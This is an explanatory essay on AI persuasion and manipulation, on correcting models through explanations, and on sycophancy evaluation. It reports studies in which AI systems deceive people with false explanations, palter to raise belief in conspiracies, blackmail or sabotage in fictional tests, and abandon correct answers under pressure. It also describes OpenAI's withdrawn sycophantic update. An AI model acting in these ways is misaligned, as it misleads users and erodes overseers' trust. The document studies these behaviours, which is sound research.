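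Explanations made wrong verdicts more convincing. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. A wrong verdict lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

The paper's title makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. The difference was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison wasn't in the preregistered plan, and it counted movement in either direction. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. Deceptive explanations may therefore have changed beliefs more because there was more room for change. The MIT Media Lab group's project page, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in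 Misinformation*, lists another of its papers whose title calls deceptive AI systems with explanations "just as convincing as honest" ones, which would still be a problem for anyone who hopes that readers will see through a false explanation.

### Three criteria for legitimate persuasion

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence and lets them think these over, while manipulation bypasses their ability to reason. On this view, a rational argument respects the listener however strongly it influences her, because it succeeds only if it holds up when she examines it. If the lender's chatbot shows the applicant that her appeal has no grounds, she loses nothing by dropping it. Manipulating her into dropping it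 would wrong her even if that were the right decision.

Telling the two apart is harder in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects to the idea that manipulation bypasses rationality, because manipulation through peer pressure or charm doesn't always do so. It may also be sensible to take someone's word for something without consciously reasoning about it.

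Looking for manipulative tactics in the transcript isn't enough either. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in some conditions, told it to use manipulative tactics. How often the model used these tactics didn't reliably predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed.

Three more concrete criteria are easier to apply to the chatbot and the applicant:

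- What it tells her is true.
- It would not have persuaded her if its claims had been false.
- She could check the claims and answer back.

#### Are the claims true?

This criterion is the easiest to test, but an AI can meet it and still mislead. When instructed to use only true claims, GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues think it did this largely by paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. For instance, it can emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them, like the refusal letter that listed only the applicant's debts. Fact-checking each sentence separately wouldn't reveal this.

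#### Would false claims have worked as well?

The second criterion deals with persuasion that works regardless of the truth. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes rhetoric in these terms, as changing people's views with indifference to whether this helps them find the truth, and argues that it tends to undermine their autonomy. To test for this, we can have the same system argue for true and for false conclusions and compare the effects:

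$$A = \Delta_{\text{true}} - \Delta_{\text{false}}$$

Here Δ is how far people move towards the conclusion the system argues for. If *A* is near zero or negative, being persuaded by the system is no evidence that the system is right. The fourth column of the conspiracy table gives approximate values of *A*, since nearly all the theories were false. GPT-4o fails the test both with and without its safeguards, but passes, though not perfectly, when instructed to make only true claims.

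That improvement came from the model, not from the listeners. In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy conversations, whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People may be somewhat better at judging logic than facts. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations were less convincing when they didn't logically support the verdict, though their 2024 preprint reports a significant effect only for false headlines.

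If listeners can't tell whether a claim is true, they have to rely on the speaker to make it only if it is. Patients rely on an honest doctor in this way, because they can't check what she tells them but have reason to think she wouldn't say it if it were false. The applicant therefore needs evidence about the chatbot as well as about its arguments. The lender could provide some by testing the chatbot on past refusals, including mistaken ones, and showing that it talks people out of appealing only when the refusal was right.

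We can also apply the criterion after the conversation by checking whether the new belief survives once the person learns that the claims were false. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation with an AI rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This suggests the belief had rested on the claims, although the second AI was persuading them too. In the fourth experiment, correcting the AI that had argued against conspiracies left its effect in place, so corrections don't automatically undo whatever came before.

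#### Could she check and answer back?

All of these conversations let people reply, so they all formally meet the third criterion. But if an AI makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, the listener has about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read it and type a reply. A coached debater who made 4.6 claims in the same time would leave her about three minutes for each. Even if each of the AI's claims were easy to check, she couldn't check them all. People also heard only one side, whereas judges of AI debates had a second system looking for mistakes in the first one's case.

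People who think rational argument always respects the listener can reply that giving someone many good reasons is hardly manipulation. Whether this reply works depends on why more claims persuade more people. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possibilities, and the data don't show which is right. Each claim may add some weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular person cares about, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with careful thought, but the third resembles what Steyvers and colleagues found, that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting wrong answers.

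There is some evidence that the AI didn't simply overwhelm people. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, but 14% of the AI's effect remained months later, compared with 5% of the humans' effect. This evidence is weak because so little of either effect remained. The results from the restricted AI are also inconclusive, because it gave people both fewer claims and more time to think about them. A better experiment would present the same 37 claims over an hour, with sources, and let people look things up. If the effect stayed the same, the volume objection would be much weaker.

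Telling people that they are talking to an AI might make them check its claims more. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved in a debate were more critical of the arguments. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may also become warier without getting better at finding false claims.

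People's sense of having learned something is as poor a guide here as in the tests of understanding. In the policy conversations, that sense was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. A better test would be to ask the applicant, a day after she drops her appeal, which facts changed her mind, whether they are true, and what the best argument for appealing would have been. If she can say only that the chatbot made a strong case, it persuaded her without explaining much.

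## Explaining a correction to an AI system

A loan officer can overrule a model's wrong refusal, but the model will make the same mistake with the next similar applicant unless someone also corrects the model. Giving it the right answer may not be enough, because a model can give right answers for a bad reason, and then there is no wrong answer to correct.

Suppose a classifier looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, every ill patient came from a hospital that prints a tag in the corner of its images, and no healthy patient did. This is a realistic worry, since Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, cite models that used hospital tags to diagnose pneumonia. Our classifier calculates

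$$\text{score} = w_s \times \text{shadow} + w_t \times \text{tag}$$

where each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and reports pneumonia above 0.5. All the ill patients have a shadow on the lung, and none of the healthy ones do. A "tag classifier" with weights of 0.2 for the shadow and 0.8 for the tag therefore scores every ill patient 1 and every healthy patient 0. So does a "shadow classifier" with weights of 1 and 0. More labelled images of the same kind couldn't tell the two apart. But at a hospital that doesn't print tags, the tag classifier gives an ill patient 0.2 and misses her pneumonia.

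### Correcting the explanation

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning, in which a person corrects the model's explanations as well as its answers. The model picks a case, predicts the answer and shows a feature attribution. If the answer is wrong, the person gives the right one. If the answer is right but the attribution highlights an irrelevant feature, such as a tag in an image, the person marks that feature. The program then copies the image, changes the tag, keeps the same answer and retrains the model with the copy included.

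In our example, one copy is enough. An ill patient's X-ray with the tag erased still has the label "ill", but the tag classifier gives it 0.2, so only weights of 1 and 0 fit all the images exactly.

Teso and Kersting tested this on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the correct label in training but was random in the test. Accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% when the corrections added one altered copy of each training image. The researchers generated these corrections by simulating a person who always found every irrelevant patch.

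Real people notice when a model's reasons are bad, at least in simple cases. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same series of predictions with different explanations. When the explanations came to highlight the right pixels, 65% believed the model had learned the right rule, compared with 12% when they didn't.

### Penalising the wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the correction into the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

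$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

The first term is the usual prediction error, where *y<sub>nk</sub>* is 1 if *k* is the right answer for case *n*, and *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* is the probability the model gives it. In the second term, *A<sub>nd</sub>* is 1 if the person has marked input *d* as irrelevant to that case and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change in the input would change the model's output, so this term penalizes the model for being sensitive to inputs the person has marked. The last term is a common addition that keeps the model's weights *θ* small. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing *λ*<sub>1</sub> so that the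 first two terms are of similar size.

For the X-ray classifier, we can use the score in place of the log probabilities. The score's sensitivity to the tag is then the tag's weight. With *λ*<sub>1</sub> = 1, the penalty per image is 0.8² = 0.64 for the tag classifier and 0 for the shadow classifier. The two are equally accurate on the training images, so the lower penalty favors the shadow classifier.

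Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey patch whose shade revealed the digit during training. When they randomised the shade at test time, accuracy was only 55%. Training with the penalty restored it to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. In another dataset, each case combined measurements of a flower with measurements of a tumour, and either set could be used to predict the answer. Without a penalty, removing the flower measurements at test time lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%. A model trained with a penalty on those measurements did almost equally well with and without them.

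Telling a model which inputs matter can also greatly reduce the number of examples it needs. On small coloured images, the model needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy from labels alone, but fewer than 100 when the penalty covered every pixel except the four corner pixels that mattered. This is a best case, because it requires somebody to know exactly which inputs matter.

### When the bad reason survives

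The penalty applies to the model's sensitivity at the training images, and a model can have low sensitivity there while still relying on the tag. Suppose the tag adds nothing to the score up to a darkness of 0.4, 0.8 from a darkness of 0.6 upwards, and an amount that rises steeply in between. If every corner in the training images has a darkness of exactly 0 or 1, small changes in darkness don't affect the score, so the penalty is 0 even though the model relies on the tag as much as before.

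Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the greatest sensitivity anywhere near each training image. In this example, a search that reached slightly further than 0.4 would find a slope of 0.8/0.2 = 4. An exact search is impractical for large networks, so they use approximations. They report accuracy about 6 points higher on average than with earlier methods. Erasing the tag from a copy of the image would also expose the problem, because the model would still give an ill patient 0.2.

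In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six ways of training on corrected explanations. They measured how strongly explanations highlighted the misleading patch in the digit images before and after training with Ross and colleagues' penalty.

| Explanation method | Highlighting of the patch before | After |
|---|---|---|
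| Input gradients, which the penalty acts on | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% |

Someone who checked only the explanation method used in training would conclude that the patch no longer affected the model. LIME, another explanation method, still highlighted the patch, but it may have been wrong, because accuracy had risen from 78.9% to 98.8%, as high as without any patches. On photographs of skin lesions, the penalty reduced the highlighting of a known misleading cue but did not improve accuracy. The corrected model's explanations highlighted the photographs' dark corners, which may be another shortcut.

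Friedrich and colleagues also tested each method with arbitrary marks. Ross and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy on the digits by 19.9 points with correct marks and 3.3 with arbitrary ones, so most of the gain depended on the marks being correct. Another method, CDEP, raised accuracy by 18.2 points with correct marks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones. A developer who tested CDEP only with correct marks would have attributed the improvement to the person's reasons, though it hardly depended on them.

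*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared penalties on explanations with changes to the training data. The models had to recognise clothing despite a misleading corner square, background or colour cast. The penalties increased the explanations' average focus on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Additional training on images that showed only the clothing raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The gains were clearest where the misleading cue was strong and easy to separate from the clothing. A colour cast also tints the clothing, so cutting out the background doesn't remove it.

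These gains are much smaller than those of Ross and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks were harder and the averages include weak cues that did little harm. The difference between the approaches still makes sense, because a model that relies on the tag makes mistakes on training images without it, while a penalty on the explanation may only make the tag less visible in the explanation. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) likewise finds that misleading information can persist inside a model and affect its predictions even after training meant to remove its influence. A loan model with a penalty on postcodes might infer the postcode from other inputs.

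### Reasons that a mark can't express

Marking an input as irrelevant is a very limited way to give a reason. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) describes several other ways. The examples here are things a loan officer might tell the model.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| A required input or rule | "Her income should count, because it is above 45,000." |
| A difference between two cases | "I refused him and not her because his debts are much larger." |
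| Importance weights | "Income 0.8, debts 0.4, missed payment 0.2." |
| An intermediate feature | "This was a one-off lapse", which is not an input but which she can see in the payment history |
| Free text | "She missed the payment because she was in hospital." |

This conceptual paper identifies problems but does not solve them. For example, splitting a comparison into two separate reasons loses information about what the cases have in common. People also give reasons that apply only to cases like the one they are judging. An employer may choose one candidate for her publications and another for his industrial experience, and a program that treated either reason as a general rule would misjudge other candidates.

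### Giving reasons to a language model

A language model accepts free text directly. If the officer explains the hospital stay to a loan chatbot, the explanation can influence the chatbot's replies while it remains in the context, the text the model receives as input. The model itself doesn't change, so a new conversation starts without the explanation unless the software saves it and adds it to the new context.

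A prompt can also include worked examples with reasons. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025), one example pairs "A kid doing a trick on a skateboard" with the claim that the kid is eating lunch in a cafeteria. The label is "contradiction", and the reason is that nobody can do both at once. The paper reports that exploring explanations makes in-context learning more robust. But a language model wrote the reasons after it was given the labels, so the result doesn't show how well models use a person's correction.

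Developers can train a model on written feedback for a more lasting effect. Standard training on human preferences uses data on which of two replies someone preferred, but not on why. Dix and colleagues imagine a teacher who prefers one explanation because its vocabulary suits her pupils. From her choice alone, the model might instead learn to write shorter answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that trained a model to pay more attention to words that appeared in explanations, which significantly improved its performance. This suggests that a model can learn more from labels with reasons than from labels alone, though the method used the reasons only to pick out words.

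Developers can also train a model on general principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in 2024, teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. A model can know how a policy applies to a request without knowing why the policy exists, so a gain from this method wouldn't by itself show that explaining the reasons for a policy helps. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic has published for its Claude models, as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that the constitution teaches the chatbot "how to think, not just what to do".

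### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, come closest to testing whether giving reasons adds anything. They put Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional situations in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Then they trained it on different sets of texts and measured how often it took these actions.

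| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar situations in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also discusses its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final revision against the constitution | 19% |

The difference between 15% and 3% is large, but the reasons may not explain all of it. The researchers got answers with more ethical reasoning by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be transparent and oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training, but the instructions may also have changed the answers' tone, length or choice of action. The final revision of the advice could have improved both the reasons and the recommendations. A cleaner experiment would keep the actions identical and replace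 the reasons with irrelevant text of the same length. Anthropic also ran these tests on its own model. Language models wrote the training texts, so no person was explaining a correction.

The advice data provide better evidence that the model learned something general. In training, the model only advised a user who faced a dilemma, but in the test it had to act itself. The advice dataset contained only about 3 million tokens, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than models trained on situations like those in the main test.

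Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents included both principles and descriptions of good behaviour, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reasons either.

### Checking that the model took in the reason

Suppose a loan officer tells a model, "Ignore this missed payment. She was in hospital, so it's weak evidence of how reliably she pays." To test whether the model learned the reason, we need new cases in which applying the reason gives a different answer from repeating the correction.

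| New applicant | If the model only learned to react to "hospital" | If it took in the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment while in hospital | Ignores the payment | Ignores the payment |
| Missed a payment because of the bank's error | Counts the payment | Ignores the payment |
| Missed a payment in January and was in hospital in June | Ignores the payment | Counts the payment |

We would learn nothing from testing only applicants like the first. To measure what the reason added, we also need to give other copies of the model the correction with no reason or with an irrelevant one. Suppose the model decides 40 of 100 cases like the last two correctly after the correction alone, 42 with an irrelevant reason and 75 with the real one. The content of the reason then accounts for about 33 of the 75 correct decisions (75 minus 42).

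For images, Dembinsky and colleagues measure accuracy when only the object is visible and subtract accuracy when only the misleading cue is visible. With equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the tag classifier gets 50% right from the shadow alone and 100% from the tag alone, so it scores −50 points. The shadow classifier scores +50. Unlike an attribution, this test doesn't depend on any explanation method.

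Asking the model to repeat the reason is a much weaker test. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, and they take this as a sign that the models hadn't just memorised it. But training on more documents could improve both recall and behaviour without one causing the other. After this training, the models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

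Changing a detail that shouldn't matter can reveal what a model learned from its training. In one version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The reasons against sabotage don't depend on the name, so the model's earlier safety training seems to have taught it, in part, how a character called Claude behaves.

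## Testing whether an AI gives way to good arguments only

When a loan officer gives a chatbot a sound correction, the chatbot should accept it. An applicant who disputes the chatbot's account of her file may be wrong, so the chatbot should change its answer only if her reason is good. A model can fail by abandoning a right answer or by keeping a wrong one. Most research has concentrated on the first error, called sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence it has.

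### Counting both errors

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and someone then challenges every answer. The model abandons 20 of its right answers and 15 of its wrong ones, which leaves it with 60 + 15 = 75 right. Its score fell even though it corrected three-quarters of its mistakes. The table compares it with three other models.

| How the model responds | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned | Final score |
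|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Always gives in | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 20 |
| The model above | 20 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75 |
| A more selective model | 5 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 90 |

A test that counted only the first error would give top marks to the model that never changes, which nobody can correct. Counting only the second would favour the one that always gives in. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, therefore use a measure from Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*:

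$$S = U - F$$

Here *U* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *F* is the share of right answers that it abandons. The first two models in the table both score 0, and the third scores 75% − 25% = 50 points. The third model's accuracy still fell because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so *S* should be reported with the final accuracy.

Even a bare objection can be a good reason to change an answer, depending on when people object. By Bayes' rule,

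$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{challenge})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{challenge})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{challenge} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{challenge} \mid \text{right})}$$

For a model that is right 80% of the time, the first ratio on the right-hand side is 1/4. If a tester challenges every answer, the second ratio is 1 and the model should ignore the challenge. But if knowledgeable users challenge 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the second ratio is 9, and a challenged answer is wrong 69% of the time. A test that challenges every answer could therefore penalise a model for giving way when challenged, even if doing so works well with such users.

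Real models don't seem to follow this rule. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that the same models, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, held too firmly to their first answers but also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

### Five kinds of challenge

Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is a prime number. It isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91.

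| Challenge | Example | Model's answer so far | Good reason to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare disagreement | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Not prime | No, though it could check again |
| Claim of authority | "My maths teacher says it's prime." | Not prime | No |
| False argument | "You can't divide it by 2, 3 or 5, so it's prime." | Not prime | No |
| Repeated pressure | Any of these, ten times over | Not prime | No |
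| Sound argument | "It's 7 times 13." | Prime | Yes |

Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli (2025) test the effect of authority by comparing a neutral version of a question with one in which an authority backs a false answer. They also track the probability the model gives each answer, which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) creates false arguments by having a language model invent a short justification and an academic paper to cite, in support of both right and wrong answers. A model that corrects a wrong answer because of an invented paper does so for a bad reason, so counting corrected answers isn't enough to show that it responds to good arguments.

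In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) use real evidence, such as a Wikipedia passage or a worked solution. They give evidence only when the model's answer was wrong, and push back without evidence only when it was right, so a model that believed every document and ignored every user would get a perfect score. The test would be stronger if some of the documents were false.

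### The early results

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants with the bare objection from the table. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Accuracy also fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even if he said he was really not sure.

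In the same year, Xu and colleagues tested whether arguments could persuade models of falsehoods. As Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) describe the test in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, a model answers a factual question, and an adversary then argues for a false answer over several rounds. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 70B with logical-sounding arguments, the model adopted the false answer 60.8% of the time.

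### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models do much better on the early tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small trial of the type of test Sharma and colleagues used. In that trial, 22 of 24 results showed no sycophancy, and the paper concludes that the test no longer separates good models from bad.

Nee and colleagues measured both errors on four-option questions. The user suggested a wrong option if the model had answered correctly, and the right option if it had not. The table shows six of their ten models. The last column is calculated from the other three.

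| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right after the suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 8.3% | 79.9% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 4.7% | 59.0% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.1% | 3.9% | 31.6% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9% | 47.6% | 99.8% | 65% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5% | 100% | 100% | 32% |

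Claude Sonnet 4 is more selective than Gemini 2.5 Flash (63 points compared with 54), but it would lose 12 points of accuracy, while Gemini would lose 2. Gemini's figure for corrected answers is rough because Gemini got only about 26 questions wrong. The users in this test gave no reasons, so it measures whether a model can recognise the right answer once someone names it, which is useful but different from weighing an argument.

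A model that resists one kind of challenge may still give way to another. Nee and colleagues challenged models' answers with doubt, a claim of authority and a wrong suggestion. GPT-4o mini rarely accepted the wrong suggestion, but only 29.8% of its answers stayed right through all three challenges. Gemma3-4B abandoned 36.5 percentage points more of its right answers when the user cited an authority than when the user only expressed doubt, while Qwen3-4B showed no clear difference between the two.

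Even the models of September 2026 often give way in longer conversations. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user sent five messages to each of eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, responding to the model's replies. On average, the models dropped a supported position without new evidence in 33% of conversations, with a range of 14% to 46%. They always updated when new evidence called for it.

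That zero is encouraging, but only about 54 of the scenarios targeted this error, and another language model judged the conversations. The 33% isn't a rate for everyday use either, because the researchers selected scenarios in which a model had already failed, and most concern advice rather than questions with a definite answer. Five messages may also be too few. *SPINE* (2026), which pressures models for up to 25 turns, found that models were still giving way after the fifth.

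Models are probably better at resisting bad arguments when they can check the original source. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested models on correcting faulty stored information while subjecting them to four rounds of pressure and a made-up source. The models could return to the original source during the task. The most capable ones held firm in 90% to 100% of cases, and a small one in at most 27%.

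### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

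OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training. Users in a small trial liked the new model, and it did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with behaviour block a release.

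Training an AI on people's approval plausibly encourages it to agree with them. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons in which people had chosen between two replies, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful replies.

But approval may not be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected. Every version with further training did drop answers, and that training includes imitating good replies as well as learning from preferences. When the objection named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.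 A model weighing the objection against its own evidence would have given up the loosely held ones more often.

### Training a model to yield and to resist

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to reduce both errors at once. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, which produced a tree of possible conversations. Each reply *y* gets a score that depends on where it leads:

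$$s(y) = \mathrm{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \text{replies to } y} s(y')$$

The first term is 1 if the reply contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. A reply of "I disagree" contains no answer, but it scores 2 if it leads to two right answers later. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. The better reply resisted in half the cases and gave way in the other half. For comparison, they trained other copies on only one kind of case. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

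| Training | Adopted a false answer | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1%, 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2%, 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9%, 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2%, 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only to resist nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept a correction, and in some runs the model refused to answer questions at all. Balanced training improved on the untrained model on every measure. But the model adopted false answers somewhat more often than after training only to resist, though the runs varied so much that this may be chance. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, accepted 59.2% of right corrections after balanced training, down from 65.6% before. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that such training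 could make models more stubborn and harder to control.

It is less clear that the training taught models to recognise good arguments. In an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities the model gave to the two competing answers alone predicted, in 96% of cases, whether it would switch. None of the other factors in the analysis measured the quality of the argument. A model that switches whenever it gives the alternative a higher probability will do well on trivia, where it often already gives the correct answer some probability, but it might reject a sound argument for a surprising conclusion.

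Later work suggests that it is hard to train a model to resist pressure and still accept evidence. Ma and colleagues trained four small models to do one or the other, or both. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to resist, the rate at which it yielded to pressure on a set of fact-checking questions fell by 32.9 points, but the rate at which it corrected its mistakes when given evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Training for both aims failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The parts of the network behind the two behaviours overlapped substantially, which may be why suppressing one often damaged the other.

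When Ma and colleagues presented the same note as the user's own opinion instead of a reference, all four untrained models corrected fewer of their mistakes. Qwen3-8B corrected 40.0% of them, down from 53.7%. A user may have some trouble correcting such a model even when she has the facts.

Instructions can also reduce sycophancy without any training. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1% of conversations for GPT-6 Astra, but failures to respond properly to what the user had shared about her feelings or situation rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Instructions that also asked for warmth avoided this rise and reduced sycophancy to 8.2%. Those instructions may work less well elsewhere because the researchers had tuned them to their own scoring rules.

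### Whether a changed answer is a changed belief

A person who says "fine, you're right" may only want to end the argument. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule this out for models, and that researchers don't agree on whether language models have beliefs. We can still ask whether a model's new answer persists, spreads to related questions and shows up in the model's internal states, as a new belief would.

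It is hard to test whether a change in a model's belief persists. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) asks GPT-4o-mini the original question again without the persuasion, and counts a changed answer as a real change of belief. But a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so if nothing from it remains in the context, a changed answer can only be random variation. If something does remain, the model may still be going along with the user. It might be better to keep the conversation in the context and give the model a new task that depends on the answer, such as writing a note for someone who wasn't part of the argument.

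Such a task would also test whether a model that changes its view changes related beliefs too. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) treats a belief as more central the more other beliefs depend on it, as navigation and time zones depend on the Earth's shape. In one of its conversations, DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 agreed that the Earth is flat after the user made the disagreement about personal trust. If the model still calculated time zones for a round Earth after that, its agreement would have changed little beyond that one statement.

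Models sometimes seem to agree with a claim even when they have the information to correct it. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants able to name a poem's true author often went along with a user who credited someone else. In *SPINE*, models often conceded the point while their reasoning traces still supported the correct position. The *SPINE* result is only suggestive, because a trace may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning.

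Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three supposed modes of sycophancy whose outputs looked much alike. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the model's activations separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Similar statements of agreement can therefore come from different internal states, although some of the difference may reflect the situations that produced them rather than how the model came to agree.

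In *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), eight models failed to correct false statements in 19% to 90% of cases when the statements came as part of a routine task, despite signs that the models had registered the errors. Adding a learned "correction" direction to the activations of two small models made them correct substantially more errors. This supports the idea that the models had the right information and didn't use it. To rule out that the added direction simply makes a model more argumentative, one would also have to check how often the model "corrects" true statements.
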